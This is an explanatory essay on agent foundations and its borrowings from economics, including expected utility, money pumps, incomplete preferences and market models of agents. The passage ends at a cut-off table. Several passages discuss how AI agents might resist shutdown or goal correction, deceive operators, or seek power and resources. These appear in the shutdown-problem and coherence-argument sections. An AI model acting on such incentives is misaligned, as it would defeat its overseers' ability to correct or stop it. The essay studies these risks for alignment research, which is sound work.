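# Which Economic Formalisms Survived in Agent Foundations and Which Were Abandoned

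## What agent foundations borrowed from economics

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents and their goals, beliefs and decisions. Researchers pursue it mainly to help with AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals beneficial to people. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a hypothetical machine far more capable than any of these. Researchers want to know what makes something an agent, what they can rely on it to do, and how to define its goals and beliefs precisely enough to prove something about them.

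Economists had worked on related questions for most of a century, and the founders of agent foundations borrowed many of their formal tools. They adopted expected utility as the standard account of rational choice, and also drew on revealed preference, bargaining theory, mechanism design, models of markets and bounded rationality. Some of these ideas are still influential in 2026, while others have few remaining users.

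### Origins and present state

Agent foundations takes its name from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein started from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They argued that testing alone could never justify confidence in a machine smarter than its testers, because such a machine would meet situations nobody had foreseen, and that its makers also needed an exact statement of the problem it was supposed to solve.

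Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Shannon in effect answered him in 1950 by describing ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program works without the idea of it.

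MIRI later added the phrase "agent foundations" to the paper's title to distinguish this agenda from another it was about to pursue in parallel, according to a July 2016 note on *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). By its own account, MIRI began concentrating on agent foundations in 2013. From 2017 to 2020, it prioritized more engineering-heavy research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that it was now putting public communication and policy change first because its leaders had grown pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had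 eliminated the team and that he was seeking funding.

The work has since been scattered among independent researchers, small organisations and a few academics. Iliad planned Agent Foundations 2026, the third conference in a series, for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March (*Announcing*). AFFINE, which runs a month-long alignment seminar near Prague, listed Demski, Elliott Thornley and Cole Wyeth among its mentors for spring 2026. Its organisers describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers still lack an agreed framework. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites working mathematicians to take up open problems about agents, goals and beliefs.

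### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recasts most of the agenda's problems as aspects of a single problem. It compares Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy has no clean input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot model it accurately. Because she is made of the same material as everything around her, she can reason about and alter herself, and parts of her may come to work against the whole.

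There is a good theory for Alexei. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer can run AIXI, so it can't exist in any of the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and they had no comparable theory for Emmy.

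Even a trivial choice can be a problem for an agent that reasons about its own behavior. Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. To compare the two, it has to work out what would follow from taking each. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then the probability of it taking the five is zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if it took the five gives zero divided by zero.

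An agent that reasons by proof can take five dollars when it could have taken ten. Suppose it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Now let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove that the provability of P implies P can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P. Given enough time to search, the agent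 proves P and takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant borrow from economics when they describe robust delegation, the problem of making a more intelligent successor that still serves its maker's goals. They treat it as a special kind of principal-agent problem, in which one party must rely on another to act on its behalf. Robust delegation is one of four parts into which they divide the study of embedded agency. The other three are decision theory, which concerns how an agent that is part of its environment can choose; embedded world-models, which are models small enough to fit inside the world they describe; and subsystem alignment, which means keeping an agent's parts from pursuing ends of their own.

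### The shared vocabulary

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, which one an agent weakly prefers, meaning which one it finds at least as good as the other. *Rationality* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey for economists, follows the textbooks in including two conditions in the definition. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent finds *a* at least as good as *b*, and *b* at least as good as *c*, it also finds *a* at least as good as *c*. It is useful to keep completeness separate from the definition, since an agent might have incomplete preferences, with pairs of options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good.

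A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Only the order of the numbers matters when outcomes are certain, but their spacing also matters in a choice between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive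 number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which choice is better.

Because utilities can be rescaled this way, they can't be compared across people. If utility measures only a person's own preferences, nothing makes Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10. Economists therefore often use a weaker standard that needs no common unit. An outcome is Pareto efficient when any change that helps one party hurts another. This standard is so undemanding that giving Alice the whole cake is Pareto efficient if she likes cake.

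A procedure is incentive-compatible when each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. The usual example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them.

Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best policy in some comparison class would have earned. If an investor follows a changing mix of ten advisers, her regret is the best single adviser's return minus her own. The comparison class matters because, if all ten advisers are bad, she can have low regret and still earn poor returns.

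The shutdown problem, which originated in alignment research, is to design a competent agent that shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent or cause the request. Soares and Fallenstein posed it as a toy version of a larger problem, which is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off or change that goal. They wanted preferences that would give the agent no incentive to deceive its operators. They thought penalizing deception was hopeless because a clever agent would find a way around the definition of deception.

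### The borrowed theories

Expected utility is the oldest idea that agent foundations borrowed from economics. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic basis in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of a utility function. Leonard Savage later extended the approach to cases such as elections and horse races, where the probabilities are not given and the agent must use its own. Early AI researchers needed some notion of intelligence, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* recounts that rationality in roughly this sense prevailed.

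Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to rebuild consumer theory on choices alone, without reference to pleasure or any other mental quantity. An economist who observes enough purchases can check whether they fit a single preference ordering and, if they do, recover it. This method, called revealed preference, appeals to anyone who wants a machine to learn what people value by watching them.

In papers from 1960 and 1972, Leonid Hurwicz treated institutions as something to design. The designer starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information will bring it about, rather than predicting how people behave under given rules. Someone overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do is in a similar position.

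John Nash's "The Bargaining Problem" (1950) concerns two parties who would both gain from an agreement but must settle how to divide the gain. Nash showed that the only solution satisfying a short list of conditions is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility over what each would get without a deal. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Alignment researchers have wanted such results for machines that serve several people, and for single agents made up of several parts.

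In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), Herbert Simon attacked the assumption that agents can calculate everything, and described agents with limited time and knowledge who might settle for an option that is good enough. Agent foundations also borrowed economists' view of markets as a way to pool information. In logical induction, market prices serve as a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

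### What economists could afford to assume

Economists could usually idealise the individual chooser because they were seldom trying to explain individuals. Blume and Easley write that they are interested in social phenomena such as the behaviour of a market. They think it reasonable to model traders in a financial market as handling probabilities correctly, supposing that traders who do not will either fail or be too few to move prices much. The designer of a single powerful machine cannot rely on this reasoning, because there are no other machines to offset the error if the idealisation is false of that one.

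Unlimited computation is the clearest case. Levine calls it a "serious drawback" of the classical picture that agents must update their beliefs exactly and then optimise over an exponentially large set of possible futures. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Under standard probability theory, anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out, because the theory cannot represent a reasoner who knows the facts but has not yet worked out their consequences. All real reasoners have consequences left to work out, and an agent that reasons about its own program always will.

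Economists also place the agent outside the world it models. In the standard set-up for expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, "states" are things beyond the decision-maker's control, and no state rules out any act. This works for deciding whether to carry an umbrella when it might rain, but it fails for a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the program holds its copy's move fixed while it considers its own, it will defect. But the two programs must make the same move, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates.

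*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct attempt at repair, in which AIXI treats its own actions as products of the same rules that generate its observations, and reports that useful guarantees about the actions are hard to find. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead defines an "embedded best response", in which the agent treats its own action as evidence about itself and the rest of the universe.

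Most economic models also assume a fixed boundary around each agent, so it is settled from the start who the consumers and firms are. Agent foundations cannot always assume this. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the world contains a second robot with Emmy's code and experiences, it is unclear whether she should think of herself as controlling one body or two. A single agent can also create another inside itself. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may set up a subroutine to make money, resulting in two agents with different goals.

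Economists usually treat preferences as fixed. As Blume and Easley describe this account, the agent's ranking exists independently of the options on offer and the context of choice. Alignment researchers cannot simply adopt this assumption, since they want people to be able to correct a machine's goals after switching it on. Even if nobody changes a goal, what it refers to may become unclear when the machine's model of the world changes. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent built to produce diamond, which its makers have defined by an arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to identify which features of the new model count as atoms.

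Economists themselves have dropped some of these assumptions. Blume and Easley note that general equilibrium theory, the study of how all markets clear at once, can be developed without assuming that preferences are complete or transitive. So a borrowed formalism could fail in agent foundations because researchers used the textbook version when a more general one was available.

### Durable, transformed, abandoned

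Whether a borrowed theorem survived depends on whether the field still uses it, since a proved theorem stays true regardless. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. The claim that an advanced AI system would meet those conditions is separate, and one can reject it without disputing the proof. Blume and Easley complain of a similar problem in economics, where authors defend a description of how people choose with arguments about how people ought to choose.

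An import is durable if later work in agent foundations still builds on its theorems, not just its vocabulary. It is transformed if it lasted only after researchers removed one of its assumptions, such as completeness or unlimited computation. It is abandoned if its proponents withdrew its central claim or if no later work builds on it. Losing institutional support does not make an import abandoned. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team because its leaders thought time was short, but that judgement about the pace of AI doesn't settle whether any particular piece of the mathematics was sound or useful.

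## Expected utility and the threat of exploitation

Agent foundations took a mathematical language for describing goals from expected utility theory, along with a prediction that a sufficiently advanced AI system would behave like an expected-utility maximiser. The reasoning was that any other agent could lose money or other resources for nothing, and a capable system would not let that happen. Researchers still use the language, but the prediction now looks much weaker, mainly because it depends on completeness, an axiom that the prediction's early proponents did little to defend.

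### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent choosing among lotteries. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives the agent lottery X with probability p and lottery Z the rest of the time. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied here to lotteries. The other two concern mixtures:

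- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

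Σ P_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) u(o),

where P_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all outcomes.

The proof builds the utility function out of the agent's preferences. Suppose Alice likes cocoa best, then tea, then water. Give cocoa a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. Alice finds some gamble between cocoa and water exactly as good as tea. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of cocoa, tea has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace the tea in any lottery with this gamble. A coin flip between tea and water becomes a 0.35 chance of cocoa, so its expected utility is 0.35. Every lottery reduces to some chance of cocoa, and Alice prefers the lottery with the higher chance. The proof needs completeness because if Alice could not compare a range of these gambles with tea, there would be no single break-even point to set tea's utility.

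The theorem does not show that any person or machine satisfies the axioms, or that an agent that satisfies them has a utility function written down inside it or values any particular thing. As Thornley emphasises, the theorem also makes no reference to trades, losses or exploitation. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Showing that violating the axioms harms an agent requires a further argument.

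### Money pumps

The usual further argument is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines a job candidate in 1955 who might get any of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank pays only a little less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

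The candidate starts with contract A. The dean lets him pay $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He pays each time because he prefers the new contract to the one he holds. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could protect himself. Suppose the first two swaps are free and the last costs $20. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that if he holds B, he will pay to return to A, so accepting B means getting A minus $20. He would rather keep C, so he accepts the first swap, refuses the second and loses nothing.

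Gustafsson avoids this by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep A with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if he refuses again, to swap A for C. The candidate would accept C at the last offer. Knowing this, he would take B at the second offer, since he prefers B to C. He is therefore first choosing between A minus $20 and B, and if he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but that would have meant turning down C, which he prefers to A.

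An agent whose preferences violate independence can be exploited by a similar scheme. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), adapted from the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function satisfies both.

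To exploit such a person, Yudkowsky sets a switch to the certain $1 million and announces that a coin flip will decide whether they get to play at all. Before the flip, they have a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the flip, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back. Foresight helps here too, since nobody who expected to make the second payment would make the first. Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, rejects independence altogether for reasons to do with bargaining.

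Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent may pay a fixed sum to avoid a risk of something terrible, however tiny the risk. The agent isn't guaranteed to lose by this, though it may be a bad bargain.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thought the real argument for expected utility was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics. It concerns an agent that does not know which state the world is in. The agent follows a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes, and each policy has a payoff in each state. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected payoff under some probability distribution that gives every state a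 positive chance.

The walker in the earlier example gets 5 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry without it. Suppose there is also a flimsy umbrella, with a payoff of 2 in rain and 6 in dry weather. Neither original option dominates it, because the good umbrella does worse in dry weather and no umbrella does worse in rain. But if the walker randomly leaves the good umbrella at home 40% of the time, the average payoff is 3 in rain and 7 in dry weather, which is better than the flimsy umbrella in both. As the theorem requires, the flimsy umbrella is also never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain. The good umbrella does at least as well if that chance is 25% or more, and no umbrella does better if it is lower.

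This result is substantial because it derives probabilities, rather than assuming them, from the requirement that nothing dominate the policy. But it takes the payoffs as given. A walker who could not rank getting wet against carrying an umbrella, even as equally good, could not assign payoffs to them. Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent needs them.

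Dutch book arguments are also an incomplete defence of expected utility. If someone's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. That is a reason to have consistent beliefs, but it doesn't constrain preferences.

### The coherence argument about AI

Thornley traces the use of these ideas in AI safety to Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro proposed to derive expected utility from the absence of "vulnerabilities", preferences that cause a system to lose resources without benefit. For example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove such flaws from themselves. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked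 completeness and so assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences must be able to rank every option.

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form. In one example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange. If she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges. Her mistake was to trade at inconsistent rates, giving up four apples for each orange and then accepting only two or three apples for an orange.

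Another example is a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He might spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives with the same money. An administrator who has made no such mistake will behave as if he had put a consistent dollar value on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant. (This holds only roughly when some options are too large for the remaining budget.)

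Yudkowsky concluded that if we cannot see an advanced AI system defeating its own purposes, we should by default expect it to look like an expected-utility maximiser. He described these examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and added that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he thought a machine much more intelligent than people might still look coherent to them, because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

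In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue such strategies. It follows that these agents will be representable as maximising expected utility. Writers usually added that such agents would tend to acquire power and resources and to resist being shut down, which is why the argument became important to the case that AI is dangerous.

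### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion rules out no behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it actually makes, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any behaviour. Even the job candidate who paid the dean $60 was maximising utility if he wanted to hold C in the morning, B at noon and A in the afternoon.

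Philosophers who use money pumps face the same difficulty. Gustafsson grants that any sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms if we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This lets the axioms rule out some choices again, but it requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which we cannot infer from a machine's behaviour.

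Utility functions over histories can describe more useful behaviour than the robot's. A trading program could assign high utility to histories in which it makes a profit and has never broken the law, and zero to all others. It would satisfy every axiom and could be very good at its job, yet it would give up any profit that required a crime. So even a proof that advanced systems maximise expected utility would not show that they will try to seize resources or reject all limits on their actions.

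The natural reply is that some agents do care about resources, and the arguments have consequences for them. For example, Yudkowsky stipulates that the hospital administrator cares about the number of lives saved and not at all about money, so his spending must fit a consistent price per life. Most people who build powerful systems will want them to achieve something in the world, such as curing diseases or earning money, so such preferences are likely to be common. Shah's objection still shows that the prediction depends on an assumption about what the system cares about, which the theorems do not supply.

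### Preferences with gaps

Thornley rejects the first premise of the coherence argument. He finds that none of the theorems writers had cited shows that agents that do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Some do not involve dominated strategies, others apply only to beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness.

Thornley argues that there are two ways to lack a preference between options, and that small improvements reveal the difference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will prefer either pot once it contains eleven. But if you have no preference between receiving a Fabergé egg and recovering your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. This is his reply to the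 thought that completeness is too trivial to need a defence, which can seem right because an agent that must choose between two options will choose one, and an agent with no preference seems to be indifferent.

This objection is compatible with Shah's because the two concern utility functions over different things. Thornley holds that no utility function can represent an agent's incomplete preferences over a fixed set of options, such as the egg and the album. Shah can construct a utility function for any behavior, but it is defined over complete histories and merely redescribes what the agent did.

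Can anyone exploit an agent because it has gaps? Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. You prefer A to A−, but you have no preference between B and either of them. In the single-souring money pump, you start with A and know everything that will follow:

1. You may swap A for B. You do not prefer A to B, so your preferences permit the swap.
2. If you accepted, you may swap B for A−. You do not prefer B to A−, so your preferences permit this too.

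If you make both swaps, you end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less. But unlike the job candidate, you could refuse either swap without acting against any preference.

One simple defence is to swap only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suggested this policy in *Why Subagents?* (2019). It works here, because you never give up the egg. But it fails in the single-sweetening money pump, where the second swap is for A+, the egg plus a dollar:

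1. You may swap A for B. You do not strictly prefer B, so under Wentworth's policy you refuse.
2. If you had accepted, you could have swapped B for A+. You never get this chance, and you are left with A when you could have had A+.

Thornley proposes a different policy, now known as the Caprice rule, under which you never choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. In the souring pump, you may swap the egg for the album. But you have then turned down the egg, so you may not accept the egg minus a dollar, and you keep the album.

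In the sweetening pump, you haven't turned anything down before your first choice, so the rule works only if you also look ahead. You know you can get A+ by swapping, so keeping A would mean turning down A+ for something worse. You therefore swap A for B, and can then either keep B (the album) or take A+ (the egg and the extra dollar), neither of which is worse than anything you gave up.

Thornley also shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Such an agent would not move on to a second choice if every option there were worse than something it could have had at the first. Suppose the rule did force it to act against a preference. Having turned down A, it must reject B, which is worse than A, and take C, even though it prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is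 also worse than A. Every option at the second choice is therefore worse than A, so the agent would never have moved on.

Transitivity may be hard to keep. Ryan Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) that any plausible theory of choice for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it respects the principle that you should not prefer option A to option B when B never does worse than A. He considers the money pump against intransitive agents more serious than the one against agents with incomplete preferences.

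### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which an agent with gaps is bound to lose. You start with the egg and receive up to four offers, one at a time, until you accept one. The first is to pay $1 to keep the egg, and the second is to pay $2 to keep it. The third is to swap the egg for the album, and the fourth is to make the same swap and pay $1. If you refuse all four, you keep the egg for free.

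Gustafsson reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which you might accept because you have no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you with the album minus a dollar and could not get you anything you prefer to the album, so you would accept the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and you might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave you with the egg minus $2 and could not get you anything you prefer to the egg minus $1, so you pay the dollar.

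This reasoning depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, only the options you can still reach should affect which choices are rational, and anything you turned down earlier is a sunk cost. The Caprice rule violates the principle, since an agent following the rule may refuse the egg minus a dollar only because it once gave up the egg.

Much of the dispute over completeness is about whether it is a fault for an agent's choices to depend on options it no longer has. Gustafsson wants to establish what rationality requires, and he may be right that a rational agent should ignore those options. But Thornley points out that the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. The argument holds only if advanced systems will in fact ignore their past options, and there is little reason to expect that when a system can avoid losses by remembering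 them. A programmer could implement this by having the system keep a list of the options it has rejected.

If Thornley is right, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity are also undermined, because they all assume complete preferences. Gustafsson's argument against cycles of strict preference does not need that assumption, so it still applies to the job candidate, who can avoid being exploited by the dean only by choosing something he likes less.

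### Petersen's result

Thornley's argument is short and covers agents that know exactly what lies ahead. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) is more general. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. The second condition is harder to meet, since in both of the two-step pumps above the agent's preferences allow the loss without compelling it.

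Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adapts a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, to whole plans. At each step, the agent sets aside every plan that it likes less than another available plan, along with any that it considers exactly as good as one it has set aside. If several plans remain, it avoids those that it liked less than another plan available at an earlier point. In the souring pump, the agent prefers keeping the egg to making both swaps, so it never completes both. In the sweetening pump, it prefers making both swaps.

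Petersen proves that agents following this rule are invulnerable when they know the consequences of their choices. The result extends to uncertainty for agents that pick the best-looking plan at each step, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It also extends to agents that reason backwards, which do not need this condition. The proofs do not require transitive preferences, only that the preferences contain no cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Bradley argues that rationality requires no more than this.

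But an agent that follows such a rule might come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Once you have given up the egg for the album, you will always refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as you would if you preferred the album. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this does not show that it preferred the hay.

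Petersen proves limits on trammelling for agents that discover new choices as they go. No trammelling occurs if the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If they bring new options, some gaps may close, but others always remain. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as eggs with various sums of money and albums with various sums of money, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups. Then at least one option from each group will remain among those the agent may pick arbitrarily. The proofs do not cover cases that also involve chance events.

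Wentworth replied that an agent following this rule still completes its preferences in effect, only at the beginning. It somehow settles on a plan, then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. This correctly describes a single run, but an agent that picked the album over the egg plus a dollar might pick the egg plus a dollar if it faced the same choice again, whereas an agent with a fixed preference for the album would not. The difference matters for shutdown designs that use incomplete preferences to keep a system from caring about when it is switched off. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, also argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because the parts of such an agent could gain by contracting with one another.

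### Whether selection produces maximisers

The philosopher Adam Bales separately rejected the coherence argument on different grounds. He accepted that there were money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but objected that there was none for continuity. He agreed with Shah that the conclusion is uninformative without some limit on the utility function. His additions mostly concern the premise that advanced systems will avoid exploitation.

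Bales observes that exploitable preferences do harm only if somebody knows about them, wants to take advantage of them and is able to. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser would remain open to fraud, threats and better-informed opponents, which are the ways people usually exploit one another. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that a developer could spend on improving the system in other ways, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable in a detailed model of the world. Many successful organisations are exploitable in the technical sense. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it has the same circular preferences as the job candidate, yet companies still use majority votes.

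Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that it never needed exact maximisation. A commenter on Thornley's post noted that a very powerful system might satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one situation that never arises. No utility function would represent it exactly, but this would hardly make it less dangerous. Competition and training might well produce such systems, since developers will correct or discard those that waste resources. Bales accepts a weak version of this claim, that such pressure moves systems closer to maximisation, especially in situations they often meet.

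Thornley replied to the commenter that he was already targeting a modest claim, namely that every agent that is not a maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. If that claim is false, selection against waste affects fewer systems than it seems to. Developers would notice a system that lost money by repeatedly paying to trade in circles, but a system with gaps in its preferences that followed the Caprice rule would lose nothing, so this pressure would not remove the gaps.

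There may be other reasons to expect complete preferences. The same commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that did not seem foolish. Complete preferences may also be simpler to build, and common training methods score every outcome with a single number, which could teach a system to rank everything. These arguments are plausible, but they concern how people build AI systems, and developers could build them differently.

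### What remains

The coherence argument does not prove that advanced AI must maximise expected utility. A narrower claim has held up well. An agent that wants more of some resource, and often trades it with capable opponents, has good reason to avoid circular preferences and inconsistent prices. Whether a system wants resources in this way, and whether it can rank every pair of options, depend on how its makers designed and trained it.

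Expected utility has lasted much better as a modelling language. Researchers use its axioms to test how language models choose, and the critics of the coherence argument rely on it too. Petersen represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, each paired with probabilities. The agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set agrees, and has a preference gap when they disagree. In 1962, 45 years before Omohundro's paper, Robert Aumann showed that much of utility theory holds without completeness. An agent that satisfies the other axioms still has a utility function that assigns a higher number to whatever it prefers, although a higher number no longer guarantees a preference.

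## A market or committee as a single agent

*Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) argues that a stock market has no utility function, even though it is hard to exploit. Other traders have usually taken any riskless profit already, and prices have adjusted. This challenges the idea that inexploitable systems behave like expected-utility maximisers, and the paper proposes that a committee is often a better model of a capable system than a single maximiser. Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would have reason to turn it into a maximiser.

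### Two traders with logarithmic utilities

In a stylised account of an argument with Wentworth, Nate Soares illustrates the original claim with a market in peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility is log₁₀(peppers) + ½ log₁₀(mushrooms), and Bob's is ½ log₁₀(peppers) + log₁₀(mushrooms). Alice therefore cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Because of the logarithms, each extra pepper or mushroom is worth less to them than the one before.

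Suppose they own 90 peppers and 90 mushrooms between them, and have already made every trade that would benefit both. Many divisions of the goods fit this description, including these two:

| | Alice's holdings | Bob's holdings | Price of a mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
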